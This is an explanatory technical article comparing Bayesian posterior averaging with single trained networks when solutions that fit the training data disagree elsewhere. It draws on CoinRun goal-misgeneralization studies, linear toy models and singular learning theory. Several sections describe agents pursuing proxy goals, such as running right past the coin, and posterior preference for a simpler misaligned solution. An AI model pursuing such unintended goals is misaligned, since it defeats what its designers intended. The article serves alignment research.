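# Bayesian posteriors and single trained networks when solutions disagree outside the training data

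## Networks that agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label or an action. The output depends on the network's weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Modern networks have so many weights that many different settings fit the same examples equally well, but some of those settings give different outputs from one another on inputs unlike any of the examples.

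Ordinary training returns one of the parameter settings that fit the training data. Bayesian inference, which represents uncertainty as probabilities and updates them with data, keeps all the settings, gives each a probability, and averages their predictions using those probabilities as weights. The choice between the two methods often matters little on familiar inputs, but it can matter a lot on unfamiliar ones, especially when the network controls an agent and the settings would send it to different places.

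### The coin example

Researchers use CoinRun, a platform video game with randomly generated levels, to test learning agents. The agent starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it touches a coin. Reinforcement learning trains the agent by adjusting its weights as it plays, so that actions that led to reward become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

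In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin always lay at the far right, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the team put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. A rerun by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, suggests that the coin had little effect on the agent's behavior. On 50,000 levels with displaced coins, a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, by bumping into coins on the way.

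Treating "reach the coin" and "go right" as the only candidate rules simplifies the example. The coin had always lain beside the end wall, so the agent could also have learned to head for the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the agent continued through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. The network also output a running estimate of the reward still to come, which peaked just before the wall. One training run had therefore produced two different proxies for the coin, one in the agent's movements and another in its reward estimates.

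In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them toward a goal other than the one its training rewarded. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extend the term to any learning system and require that the system be capable of the intended task. In one example, they prompted Gopher, a large language model, with ten dialogues, each about an arithmetic expression with two unknown variables, in which the model asks for the missing values before answering. When given "6 + 2", which has no unknown variables, Gopher asked for the value of 6.

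In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many answers. A solution here is one way of behaving on all inputs that fits the training data, and many weight settings can implement the same solution.

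Two solutions can differ on new inputs from the training distribution, as when one network has only memorized its examples and another has found the pattern in them. Even solutions that do equally well on such inputs can differ on off-distribution inputs, which the training distribution never or almost never produces. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *Position*. They trained language models on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A prompt such as "abaa" has probability zero under that distribution, so how a model continues it does not affect the loss. Three models reached the same minimal test loss, two of them with extra training aimed at such prompts, but they differed widely in how often they matched the number of a's and b's when continuing such a prompt. The model with ordinary training did so in 43.7% of cases.

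### Keeping every network

Write $w$ for a complete setting of the weights and $D$ for the training data, a list of $n$ inputs $x_i$ with correct outputs $y_i$. For each input the network gives a probability to every possible output. The likelihood $p(D\mid w)$ is the product of the probabilities that it gives to the correct ones. The loss, the quantity that training lowers, is commonly the average negative logarithm of those same probabilities, so a low loss and a high likelihood are one thing in two notations. The prior $p(w)$ is a probability distribution over weights before any data come in. Bayes' rule multiplies prior and likelihood and rescales the product to a total of one. The result is the posterior:

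$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(D\mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'}$$

To predict the output $y$ for a new input $x$, the Bayesian model average takes the prediction of every weight setting and weights it by its posterior probability:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a neural network. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) approximated it by drawing samples from the posterior, which took hours on eight specialised processors even for small networks.

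A game with rewards has no correct outputs to compare against, so an agent like the one in CoinRun needs a substitute for the likelihood. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, build one from regret, the shortfall of a policy's expected reward from the best that any policy could earn. They let probability fall exponentially with regret, a convention from control theory, and arrive at a generalized posterior:

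$$p(w\mid D_n)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\exp\!\big(-n\,G_n(w)\big)\,\varphi(w)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the prior, $n$ is the number of recorded episodes, $Z$ is the normalizing constant, and $G_n(w)$ is an estimate of the regret of policy $w$. Earlier versions of the agent played the recorded episodes, so the estimate weights each episode by how much more or less likely policy $w$ is to take the same actions than the version that played it. This form of the posterior is a modelling choice, because Bayes' rule alone does not determine how to turn rewards into probabilities.

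If the coin is always at the far right in the training levels, the coin rule and the rightward rule have the same regret, so the formula's exponential factor is the same for both however many episodes the agent plays. Suppose instead that 2% of levels have the coin somewhere else, that the reward is 1, and that the rightward rule misses the coin in half of those levels. Its regret is then 0.01 higher than the coin rule's, and after 100,000 episodes the posterior odds have shifted toward the coin rule by a factor of about $e^{1000}$, which hardly any prior could outweigh.

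Actual training is less strict than this ideal because it stops at policies that are only close to optimal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the stand-in goal is also optimal for the true one. They prove that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall from optimal performance allowed in training, some policy passes training and still pursues the stand-in goal afterwards. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a policy, but the standard method did find one in their grid-world mazes. In CoinRun, however, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this problem.

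### Keeping one network

Almost all networks in use come from some form of stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The procedure starts from random weights, computes the loss on a small random batch of examples, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. In Bayesian terms the usual idealization of where it ends is the MAP solution (for maximum a posteriori), the single weight setting with the highest posterior density:

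$$w_{\mathrm{MAP}}=\arg\max_w\,\big[\log p(D\mid w)+\log p(w)\big]$$

If the prior is a bell curve around zero, the second term penalizes large weights. Izmailov and colleagues use MAP training by SGD as the baseline for judging the Bayesian average.

Even with perfect optimization, a point estimate can land on the less probable solution, because the MAP solution has the highest posterior density, while a rule's probability also depends on the volume of weight settings that implement it. Suppose the weight settings that implement the coin rule fill a region of volume 6 with density 0.1, and those that implement the rightward rule fill a region of volume 1 with density 0.4. The coin rule then holds 0.6 of the posterior and the rightward rule 0.4, but the MAP solution follows the rightward rule.

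Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe ordinary training as Bayesian inference with the whole posterior placed on a single setting of the weights. This does no harm if all the plausible settings make nearly the same predictions. They argue that modern networks don't meet this condition, because many settings fit the training data well but make different predictions elsewhere.

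A deep ensemble is a middle option between using one trained network and averaging over all the networks that fit the data. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several networks (five by default) on the same data from different random starts and average their predictions with equal weight. They present this as an alternative to Bayesian methods. Wilson and Izmailov argue that it approximates the Bayesian model average well, sometimes better than methods labeled Bayesian, because the networks settle in different regions of weight space and so capture more of the disagreement between solutions.

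Whichever label is right, equal weighting means that a solution's weight in the ensemble depends on how often training reaches it rather than on its posterior probability. If seven runs out of ten end in the coin rule, the ensemble gives that rule a weight of 0.7.

### The same level, two kinds of output

Take a changed level in which the agent stands in the middle, with the coin to its left and the end of the level to its right. Let the posterior put 0.6 on the coin rule and 0.4 on the rightward rule. The integral then shrinks to a sum of two terms, and the probability of a step to the left is

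$$0.6\times 1+0.4\times 0=0.6$$

The Bayesian model average therefore gives left a probability of 60% and right 40%. A single trained network chooses one direction with near certainty: left if it follows the coin rule, right if it follows the rightward rule. Someone who has only one of these networks cannot tell from its behaviour that another rule fitted the training levels just as well.

The split is only an illustration. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour across several random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. In other settings, separate runs do diverge. *From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026) shows ten networks that agree on their training range and disagree beyond it. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that changing only the seed can change which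 object a maze agent prefers.

A single trained network does not always follow one rule. Some of the maze agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a yellow line showed no preference between a red line and a yellow gem, and still navigated well. Such an agent might choose each object half the time. A 60/40 average across networks can therefore come from networks that each consistently follow one of two rules or from networks that each vary between them, and the average alone does not distinguish these cases.

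### Three separate questions

The 60/40 split could be a forecast, a plan or a description of the trained agent. These are different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The Bayesian average may become appropriately uncertain on unfamiliar inputs, because solutions that fit the training data can disagree there. But the average reflects only the solutions to which the prior and the network's architecture give weight, and Bayes' rule doesn't ensure that their relative weights are sensible for a kind of level absent from the training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues warn that even an exact Bayesian average isn't guaranteed to be robust when the model is wrong and the inputs come from a new domain.

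The average does not determine how an agent should act. A forecaster can just report 60/40, but an agent has to choose an action. It could redraw its choice at every step, commit to one rule for the whole level or ask for help. A mixture of actions also differs from a goal mixture, which is a set of candidate goals that all fit the training behaviour, each with a probability. The integral averages outputs, so getting a goal mixture from it requires someone to say which goal each network pursues. As we saw with the passable wall, this is awkward even for a single CoinRun agent.

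A solution's posterior probability may not predict how often training produces it. If the coin rule holds 0.6 of the posterior, the definitions do not imply that about 60% of training runs yield agents that follow it. SGD starts at a random point, and where it ends depends on the loss landscape along its path as well as on how much posterior probability lies at the end. Elliott and colleagues call the precise relation between their posterior and the distribution of SGD's endpoints an open problem.

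The order of training examples can affect a single trained network, but it does not affect a posterior computed from a fixed set of examples, because the likelihood is a product and its factors can be multiplied in any order. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to seek either one object or two different objects in succession, then let them choose between pairs of objects they had not encountered together. The agents' choices were mostly consistent, with a single score per object predicting the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second, and when the two target objects shared a colour or a shape, reversing the order of the stages could change the agent's final preference.

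## Theory: why the prior decides Bayesian predictions where the data are silent

Training data affect the posterior only through the likelihood. If two solutions have the same likelihood on every training example, their relative weight in the Bayesian model average depends only on the prior.

### Equal fit keeps the prior odds

Take two weight settings $w_a$ and $w_b$, write out Bayes' rule for each, and divide one by the other. The normalizing integral cancels, which leaves

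$$\frac{p(w_a\mid D)}{p(w_b\mid D)}=\frac{p(w_a)}{p(w_b)}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(y_i\mid x_i,w_a)}{p(y_i\mid x_i,w_b)}$$

If both settings give the same probability to the correct output of every training example, each factor in the product equals 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. More such examples only add factors of 1, so the odds are the same after a million examples as after ten.

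A solution usually covers a whole region of weight space. Let $A$ contain all the settings that implement one solution and $B$ all the settings that implement another, and suppose that every setting in both has the same likelihood $L$. Then

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{L\,P(A)}{L\,P(B)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

Suppose the prior gives probability 0.03 to the coin rule, 0.02 to the rightward rule and 0.95 to networks that cannot finish a level. Training removes nearly all of the 0.95 and rescales the rest to 0.6 and 0.4, the split in the earlier example. This changes the average prediction a great deal, because a network drawn from the prior would most likely follow neither rule, but it leaves the ratio between the two rules at 3 to 2, as it was in the prior.

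The prior decides only when the tie in fit is exact, because even a small difference in fit outweighs the prior once there are enough examples, as with the 2% of displaced coins. Even when the best settings in the two regions fit equally well, the odds can change with the amount of data if the likelihood varies within a region. The learning coefficient describes this effect.

### Weights that never affect a training prediction

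The same reasoning applies to a single weight in a network. In MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, some pixels near the border are black (zero) in every image. A fully connected network multiplies each pixel by its own weights, so the weights for these pixels don't affect any training prediction.

Izmailov and colleagues turn this into their Lemma 1. Let $w_{ij}$ be the weight from input feature $i$ to neuron $j$ in the first layer, and let $W_{\text{rest}}$ be all the other weights. Suppose that feature $i$ is zero in every training example and that the prior treats $w_{ij}$ as independent of the rest. Then

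$$p(W\mid D)=p(W_{\text{rest}}\mid D)\;p(w_{ij})$$

The posterior of $w_{ij}$ is therefore its prior. The likelihood does not depend on $w_{ij}$, because the network always multiplies that weight by zero. The numerator of Bayes' rule is then the product of $p(D\mid W_{\text{rest}})\,p(W_{\text{rest}})$ and $p(w_{ij})$, and normalizing it keeps these two factors separate.

Independence matters here because if the prior made $w_{ij}$ dependent on a weight that does affect the training predictions, learning about that weight would also change the distribution of $w_{ij}$.

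If noise makes a border pixel nonzero in a test image, each network drawn from the posterior multiplies that pixel by a random weight and passes the result to the next layer. The MAP solution sets the weight to the value where its prior density is highest. For a Gaussian prior centred on zero, that value is zero, so the pixel doesn't affect the MAP prediction.

Izmailov and colleagues extend the result from black pixels to any weighted sum of input features that takes the same value in every training example. They rotate the input coordinates so that this sum becomes a single coordinate, then apply the lemma. The lemma's condition still holds because rotation doesn't change an independent Gaussian prior with equal variances. As a check, they looked at first-layer weights along the directions in which MNIST images hardly vary. In networks sampled from the posterior, the spread of these weights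 matched the prior almost exactly, while in the MAP solution they were close to zero.

### A linear model with two features

A model with two weights is small enough to work out completely. It predicts

$$f(x_1,x_2)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$$

and each weight has a standard normal prior, with mean 0 and variance 1. In every training example the two features are equal, $x_1=x_2=t$, and the correct output is also $t$, without noise. The model's prediction there is $(w_1+w_2)\,t$, so the data require $w_1+w_2=1$ and place no other restriction on the weights.

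The weights $(1,0)$ use only the first feature and the weights $(0,1)$ use only the second, somewhat like the coin rule and the rightward rule. Both weight vectors fit the training data perfectly, as does every other point on the line through them. On the test input $(1,-1)$, where the features disagree, $(1,0)$ predicts 1 and $(0,1)$ predicts −1.

To find the posterior, we can write the weights in terms of their sum $s=w_1+w_2$ and their difference $d=w_1-w_2$. Under the prior, both have mean 0 and variance 2. Their covariance is the variance of $w_1$ minus the variance of $w_2$, which is zero, and since $s$ and $d$ are jointly normal, they are independent. The data fix $s=1$, which therefore leaves the distribution of $d$ unchanged. The prediction on $(1,-1)$ is $d$, so its posterior distribution still has mean 0 and variance 2.

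The MAP solution is the point on the line $w_1+w_2=1$ with the highest prior density, which is the point closest to the origin, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. It predicts 0 on $(1,-1)$. The Bayesian average also predicts 0, but with a standard deviation of about 1.4, while the MAP solution gives no standard deviation.

The two point predictions agree because the model is linear. Many networks pass each sum through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If this model used a ReLU and the training inputs were positive, the posterior over the weights would stay the same, but the average prediction on $(1,-1)$ would be the mean of $\max(0,d)$, or $1/\sqrt{\pi}\approx0.56$. On $(10,-10)$ it would be 5.6. The MAP solution would predict 0 in both cases. Random weights whose effects cancel out in a linear model's average prediction can therefore shift the average prediction of a ReLU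 network. Izmailov and colleagues prove a general version of this.

*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), a doctoral thesis, works through the similar case of fitting a straight line with unknown slope and intercept to a single data point. Many combinations of slope and intercept give a line through the point. The width of the posterior along this set of exact fits depends only on the prior, while its width across the set depends mainly on how much noise the likelihood allows.

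With unequal prior variances, the data affect the free direction, but only because of the prior. If $w_2$ has a prior variance of 4 and everything else is unchanged, the sum and the difference of the weights are correlated under the prior. The condition $w_1+w_2=1$ then shifts the expected weights to $(0.2,0.8)$, since the weight with the wider prior moves further. The prediction on $(1,-1)$ has mean −0.6 and variance 3.2.

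### Training runs as posterior samples

Gradient descent on the same model gives a third answer. For a training example with $x_1=x_2=t$, the gradient of the squared error is the same for both weights:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_1}\,\tfrac12\big((w_1+w_2)t-t\big)^2=\frac{\partial}{\partial w_2}\,\tfrac12\big((w_1+w_2)t-t\big)^2=(w_1+w_2-1)\,t^2$$

Each step adds the same amount to $w_1$ and $w_2$, so their difference never changes. A run that starts at $(1.2,-0.4)$ ends at $(1.3,-0.3)$ and predicts 1.6 on $(1,-1)$, which is its starting value of $w_1-w_2$.

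If we draw many starting points from the standard normal prior and train from each, every run ends with $w_1+w_2=1$, and across runs $w_1-w_2$ still has mean 0 and variance 2. This distribution is exactly the posterior, so each trained model is a posterior sample. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) calls this procedure "sample-then-optimise" and credits it to Matthews and colleagues (2017).

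Weight decay, which shrinks all weights by a small fraction at every step, removes the spread. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, each step multiplies the difference by 0.999, and after 10,000 steps less than 0.005% of it remains. Every run then predicts almost exactly 0 on $(1,-1)$, like the MAP solution, so an ensemble of such runs shows no disagreement. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) models noisy outputs and still draws from the posterior by penalizing the distance from a random draw from the prior instead of from zero, and by adding random noise to the fitting target. This penalty preserves the random difference.

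Real networks trained without weight decay also keep the starting values of weights that no training example affects. Izmailov and colleagues found that this did little harm with ordinary starting values, which are small. When they drew the starting weights from wider ranges, accuracy fell on most kinds of corrupted digits.

The ensemble matches the posterior only if the starting distribution has equal variance in every direction. With the variance of 4 on $w_2$, gradient descent still preserves $w_1 - w_2$, so the ensemble's predictions on $(1,-1)$ have mean 0 and variance 5, while the posterior's have mean −0.6 and variance 3.2. Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025) explain this gap in *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*. They prove that for linear models with more weights than examples, gradient descent starting from a Gaussian prior ends at the closest distribution to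 that prior that fits every training point. Distance here is how far the weights have to move (the 2-Wasserstein distance), whereas Bayes' rule weights the settings by their prior probability.

Something similar goes wrong in deep ensembles of very wide networks. In *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) build on a known result that a network of unlimited width, suitably scaled and trained on squared error, behaves like a linear model around its starting weights. If $f_0$ is the function that the network computes before training, $X$ the training inputs and $Y$ their outputs, the trained network predicts

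$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(Y-f_0(X)\big)$$

The neural tangent kernel $\Theta$ measures how much a gradient step on one input changes the output on another. The random starting function has covariance $\mathcal{K}$, and the trained ensemble is generally a posterior only if $\mathcal{K}$ and $\Theta$ are multiples of each other. They are not in standard networks, because training the earlier layers adds a term to $\Theta$ that has no matching term in $\mathcal{K}$.

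This qualifies Wilson and Izmailov's description of deep ensembles as approximate Bayesian averages, at least in the wide limit. There are two ways to restore the match, both discussed by He and colleagues. Training only the last layer restores it exactly but leaves all earlier layers at their random starting values. Their own method adds a fixed random function to each network to supply the missing variance. In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) obtain exact posterior samples in the same limit from networks that learn to copy a specially constructed random network. Practical networks learn new internal features, but networks in that limit do not, so these results do not establish what an ordinary ensemble samples.

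### From a prior on weights to a prior on functions

People usually have beliefs about what a network should do, not about its individual weights. *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies the map from each weight setting to the function it computes. Through this map, a prior on weights induces a prior on functions, in which each function's probability is the total prior probability of the weight settings that compute it.

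Their main example is a network with seven on/off inputs and one on/off output. There are 128 possible inputs and $2^{128}$ possible functions, almost all of which the network can express. Suppose the training set gives the correct outputs for 100 of the inputs. Then $2^{28}$ functions, about 268 million, fit it perfectly. Under a uniform prior over functions, the posterior would be 50/50 on each of the 28 remaining inputs, because half of the fitting functions output "on" there and half output "off". A Bayesian average can therefore do better than chance on those inputs only if the prior is uneven.

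Random weights induce a very uneven prior over functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. A curve fitted to the counts implies probabilities that span about 39 orders of magnitude. The functions with high probability were all simple, meaning that a compression algorithm could shorten their tables of answers. Switching between Gaussian and uniform weights hardly changed the overall curve. But the curve doesn't determine the odds between two particular functions, which matter when exactly two rules fit the data.

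The odds also depend on choices that nobody makes to express a belief. In the linear example, suppose we record $x_2$ in units half the size, which doubles its values. A standard normal prior on the new weight is equivalent to a normal prior with variance 4 on the old one, and the prediction at the input that was $(1,-1)$ in the old units moves from 0 to −0.6. Architecture has a similar effect. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) points out that replacing the ReLU with another activation function changes the distribution over functions even if the distribution over weights stays the same.

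According to *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels* (2025), it is hard to tell how a prior on weights constrains a network's output, so most researchers choose independent Gaussians with mean zero. Sources disagree about how much harm this does. *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021), a review, describes such priors as usually misspecified. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), an introductory text, reports no strong evidence that they are particularly bad, though it relies on preliminary studies of small networks and simple problems. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) recommends the Gaussian prior with equal variances.

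Function-space priors are meant to fix this by encoding beliefs about the network's outputs. Most use a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Its covariance function specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together, so a researcher can require smoothness or repetition with a known period. *FSP-Laplace* (2024) places such a prior directly on the functions a network can represent. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) instead adjusts the weight prior and the activation functions until functions sampled from the network's prior resemble those from the chosen process.

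*FSP-Laplace* reports better results where prior knowledge is plentiful, as in many scientific problems. Someone who knows that a pattern is seasonal can use a periodic prior to extend it past the last measurement. The prior-odds argument still holds, so no amount of data would correct a mistaken belief about periodicity unless the data tested that belief. "The designers wanted the coin" is also much harder to express as a covariance between outputs than periodicity is.

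Izmailov and colleagues propose a more modest fix, a prior over weights called EmpCov. It gives first-layer weights a large variance along directions in which the training inputs vary and a tiny variance, $\epsilon$, along directions in which they don't. In the linear example, the prediction on $(1,-1)$ would have variance $2\epsilon$ instead of 2. This protects the averaged prediction from noise in the unused direction. However, if the disagreement between the features is meaningful, the same prior makes the model confident in a compromise that no data support.

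### How training data reach unfamiliar inputs

Unlike $(1,-1)$, most unfamiliar inputs have predictions that the training data partly determine. The input $(1,0)$ is half of $(1,1)$, where the data determine the prediction, plus half of $(1,-1)$, where they don't. Training moves the mean prediction on $(1,0)$ from 0 to ½ and reduces the variance from 1 to ½.

In a wide network, the tangent kernel plays this role. If its value is zero between a new input and every training input, training doesn't change the network's output on the new input. Otherwise, the training errors also affect that output. Real networks use most of their weights for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so training usually changes their behaviour on both. For example, the CoinRun agents' skill at dodging enemies carried over to levels where the coin had been moved.

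Convolutional networks apply the same small filter at every position in an image, so a border pixel has no weight of its own. If that pixel is black in every training image, no weight is left undetermined as a result. Izmailov and colleagues show that a similar problem arises, however, when the small patches covered by the filter obey a linear relation throughout the training set. Moving a digit sideways preserves such relations, but random noise breaks them.

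Shared weights can also remove uncertainty without any evidence about which solution is right. If the architecture of the linear model forced $w_1=w_2$, the training data would fix both weights at ½. The posterior prediction on $(1,-1)$ would be 0 with no variance, even if the true output depended only on the first feature and was therefore 1.

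## Theory: how singular learning theory ranks solutions by posterior mass

The equal-fit rule compares weight settings that give every training example exactly the same probability. Nearby settings that fit almost as well also have posterior probability. If one solution has more of these nearby settings than another, its share of the posterior can change as data come in, even when the best settings of the two fit equally well. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory (SLT) describes how fast those shares change. It is a theory of Bayesian learning for models, such as neural networks, in which many weight settings give the same predictions.

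Singular learning theory compares phases, each a region of weight space around one low-loss configuration. The posterior probability of a phase is the total posterior probability of all the weight settings in it.

### Counting near misses

Take the best weight setting in a phase, and let $K(w)$ be the amount by which the expected loss at $w$ exceeds the expected loss there. Let $v(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability of all settings in the phase with $K(w)\le\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as a power of it:

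$$v(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. Levine (2026) works through the simplest case in *Math for AI safety*, with one weight and $K(w)=w^2$. The nearly optimal weights form an interval of length $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$. If two weights both have to be right and $K(a,b)=a^2+b^2$, the nearly optimal weights form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. If the loss depends only on $a$, the disc becomes a strip and $\lambda$ is again $\tfrac12$, because a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$.

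In the AXRP interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet says that, as a rule of thumb, $\lambda$ is half the number of squares when the loss near a minimum looks like a sum of squares. For example, a network with ten weights has $\lambda=5$ at a minimum where all ten affect the loss, and $\lambda=4$ at one where two of them can change without affecting it.

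Near some minima, $K$ is not a sum of squared coordinates. Levine's second example is $K(a,b)=a^2b^2$, which is zero along both axes. The area of nearly optimal parameters is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so $\lambda$ is still $\tfrac12$, but there is an extra logarithmic factor. In the full law this factor is $(\log(1/\varepsilon))^{m-1}$, where the whole number $m$ is the multiplicity. The multiplicity affects the ranking much less than $\lambda$ does.

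Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, define $\lambda$ so that each time the permitted excess loss halves, a fraction $2^{-\lambda}$ of the volume of parameter settings remains. If $\lambda=3$, an eighth remains, so it takes three more bits to specify a setting with half the excess loss.

Watanabe's original coefficient describes the best settings in the whole weight space. Lau and colleagues extended it to a single local minimum by counting only the weights in a ball around that minimum. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) calls this useful in practice because researchers rarely have access to a global minimum. From here on, $\lambda$ means the local version.

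### From volume to posterior odds

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use these volumes to compare two phases. If $L_n(w)$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples, the likelihood is $\exp(-nL_n(w))$, and a phase $U$ has the total

$$Z_n(U)=\int_U \exp\!\big(-nL_n(w)\big)\,p(w)\,dw$$

Dividing this by the same integral over all weights gives the posterior probability of $U$. The free energy of the phase is $F_n(U)=-\log Z_n(U)$, so the phase with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability.

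To estimate the integral, let $u$ be the best setting in $U$ and take out the factor $\exp(-nL_n(u))$. If we ignore the random gap between training loss and expected loss, the factor $\exp(-nK(w))$ remains. It is close to 1 where $K(w)$ is well below $1/n$, and close to 0 where $K(w)$ is well above it. The rest of the integral is therefore about as large as the volume $v(1/n)=c\,n^{-\lambda}$. Taking the negative logarithm gives a cost for poor fit, which grows with $n$, and a cost for complexity, which grows with $\log n$:

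$$F_n(U)=nL_n(u)+\lambda(u)\log n+O_p(\log\log n)$$

The last term stands for everything that grows no faster than $\log\log n$, including the constant $-\log c$. Watanabe's theorem makes this rigorous if the loss is analytic, a strong form of smoothness, and meets a condition on its variance. For a second phase $V$ with best setting $v$, subtracting the two free energies gives the posterior log-odds:

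$$\log\frac{p(U\mid D)}{p(V\mid D)}=n\,\big[L_n(v)-L_n(u)\big]+\big[\lambda(v)-\lambda(u)\big]\log n+O_p(\log\log n)$$

This trade-off between fit and complexity is called internal model selection. Statisticians make a similar trade-off when they choose between separate models, but here the choice is between regions of a single network's weight space. Elliott and colleagues derive a formula of the same form for reinforcement learning, with regret in place of loss.

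### A simple solution against a more accurate one

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the formula to a simple but misaligned solution $U$ and a complex but aligned solution $V$, where aligned means doing what the designers intended. The aligned solution fits the training data slightly better, but it has a higher $\lambda$. The posterior then prefers the misaligned solution as long as

$$\frac{n}{\log n}<\frac{\lambda(v)-\lambda(u)}{L_n(u)-L_n(v)}$$

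Suppose the simple solution has an extra loss of 0.01 per example, so it gives the correct outputs about 1% less probability on average, and its $\lambda$ is lower by 10. The right-hand side is then 1,000, and the two sides are equal at $n\approx9{,}100$. Leaving out the smaller terms, the log-odds for the simple solution are as follows.

| Examples | From fit | From complexity | Log-odds for the simple solution |
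|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | −10 | +69.1 | +59.1 |
| 8,000 | −80 | +89.9 | +9.9 |
| 10,000 | −100 | +92.1 | −7.9 |
| 20,000 | −200 | +99.0 | −101.0 |

The odds reverse abruptly, from about 19,000 to 1 in favor of the simple solution at 8,000 examples to about 2,700 to 1 against it at 10,000.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect aligned behavior to be the complex solution because human values involve many edge cases and contingent rules. A shortcut that agrees with the rules on most training inputs could need fewer effective parameters. They present this as a proof of concept, and the formula shows only that it can happen. Whether it does depends on the two gaps, for which 0.01 and 10 are only illustrative values. Levine calls it a central open question whether the theory's geometry also predicts where gradient descent ends up.

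### When the training losses tie

In the case above, the posterior favors the intended solution once there is enough data, because that solution fits better. If the two solutions fit equally well, the first term of the log-odds vanishes and only the term with the difference in $\lambda$ remains. The posterior odds of a solution whose $\lambda$ is lower by 1.5 then grow by a factor of $10^{1.5}$, or about 32, for every tenfold increase in data.

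A gap of 1.5 can come from just three weights. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, calculated $\lambda$ for a small network whose weight vectors settle into regular polygons. The pentagon has $\lambda=7$ and the hexagon $\lambda=8.5$, because the sixth corner fixes two more weights and a bias. (These two shapes differ in loss as well, so they aren't an example of a tie.)

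Suppose the coin rule constrains three more weights than the rightward rule, and the odds after 1,000 episodes are 3 to 2 in favor of the coin rule. After 100,000 episodes of the same kind, the odds would be about 670 to 1 in favor of the rightward rule. Collecting more levels with the coin at the far right would therefore make the intended coin rule less probable.

### Why the prior odds can still hold

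The earlier result that equally good solutions keep their prior odds applies to regions in which every setting has the same likelihood. It does not contradict this one, because a phase also contains settings that fit slightly worse.

As an example, two phases have the same minimum loss, and each is a square of side 2 under a uniform prior. In the first, $K=a^2$, so every setting on the line $a=0$ reaches the minimum. In the second, $K=a^2+b^2$, so only the center does. After $n$ examples, most of the posterior lies where $K$ is below about $1/n$. With 100 examples, this region is a strip of area 0.4 in the first phase and a disc of area 0.031 in the second, a ratio of about 13 to 1. With 10,000 examples, the areas are 0.04 and 0.00031, a ratio of about 127 to 1.

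The data never favored one perfect setting over another. However, a line and a point both have zero area, so the prior gives each probability zero and their prior odds are 0/0. All the posterior probability is on nearly perfect settings, and the data rule these out faster in the second phase.

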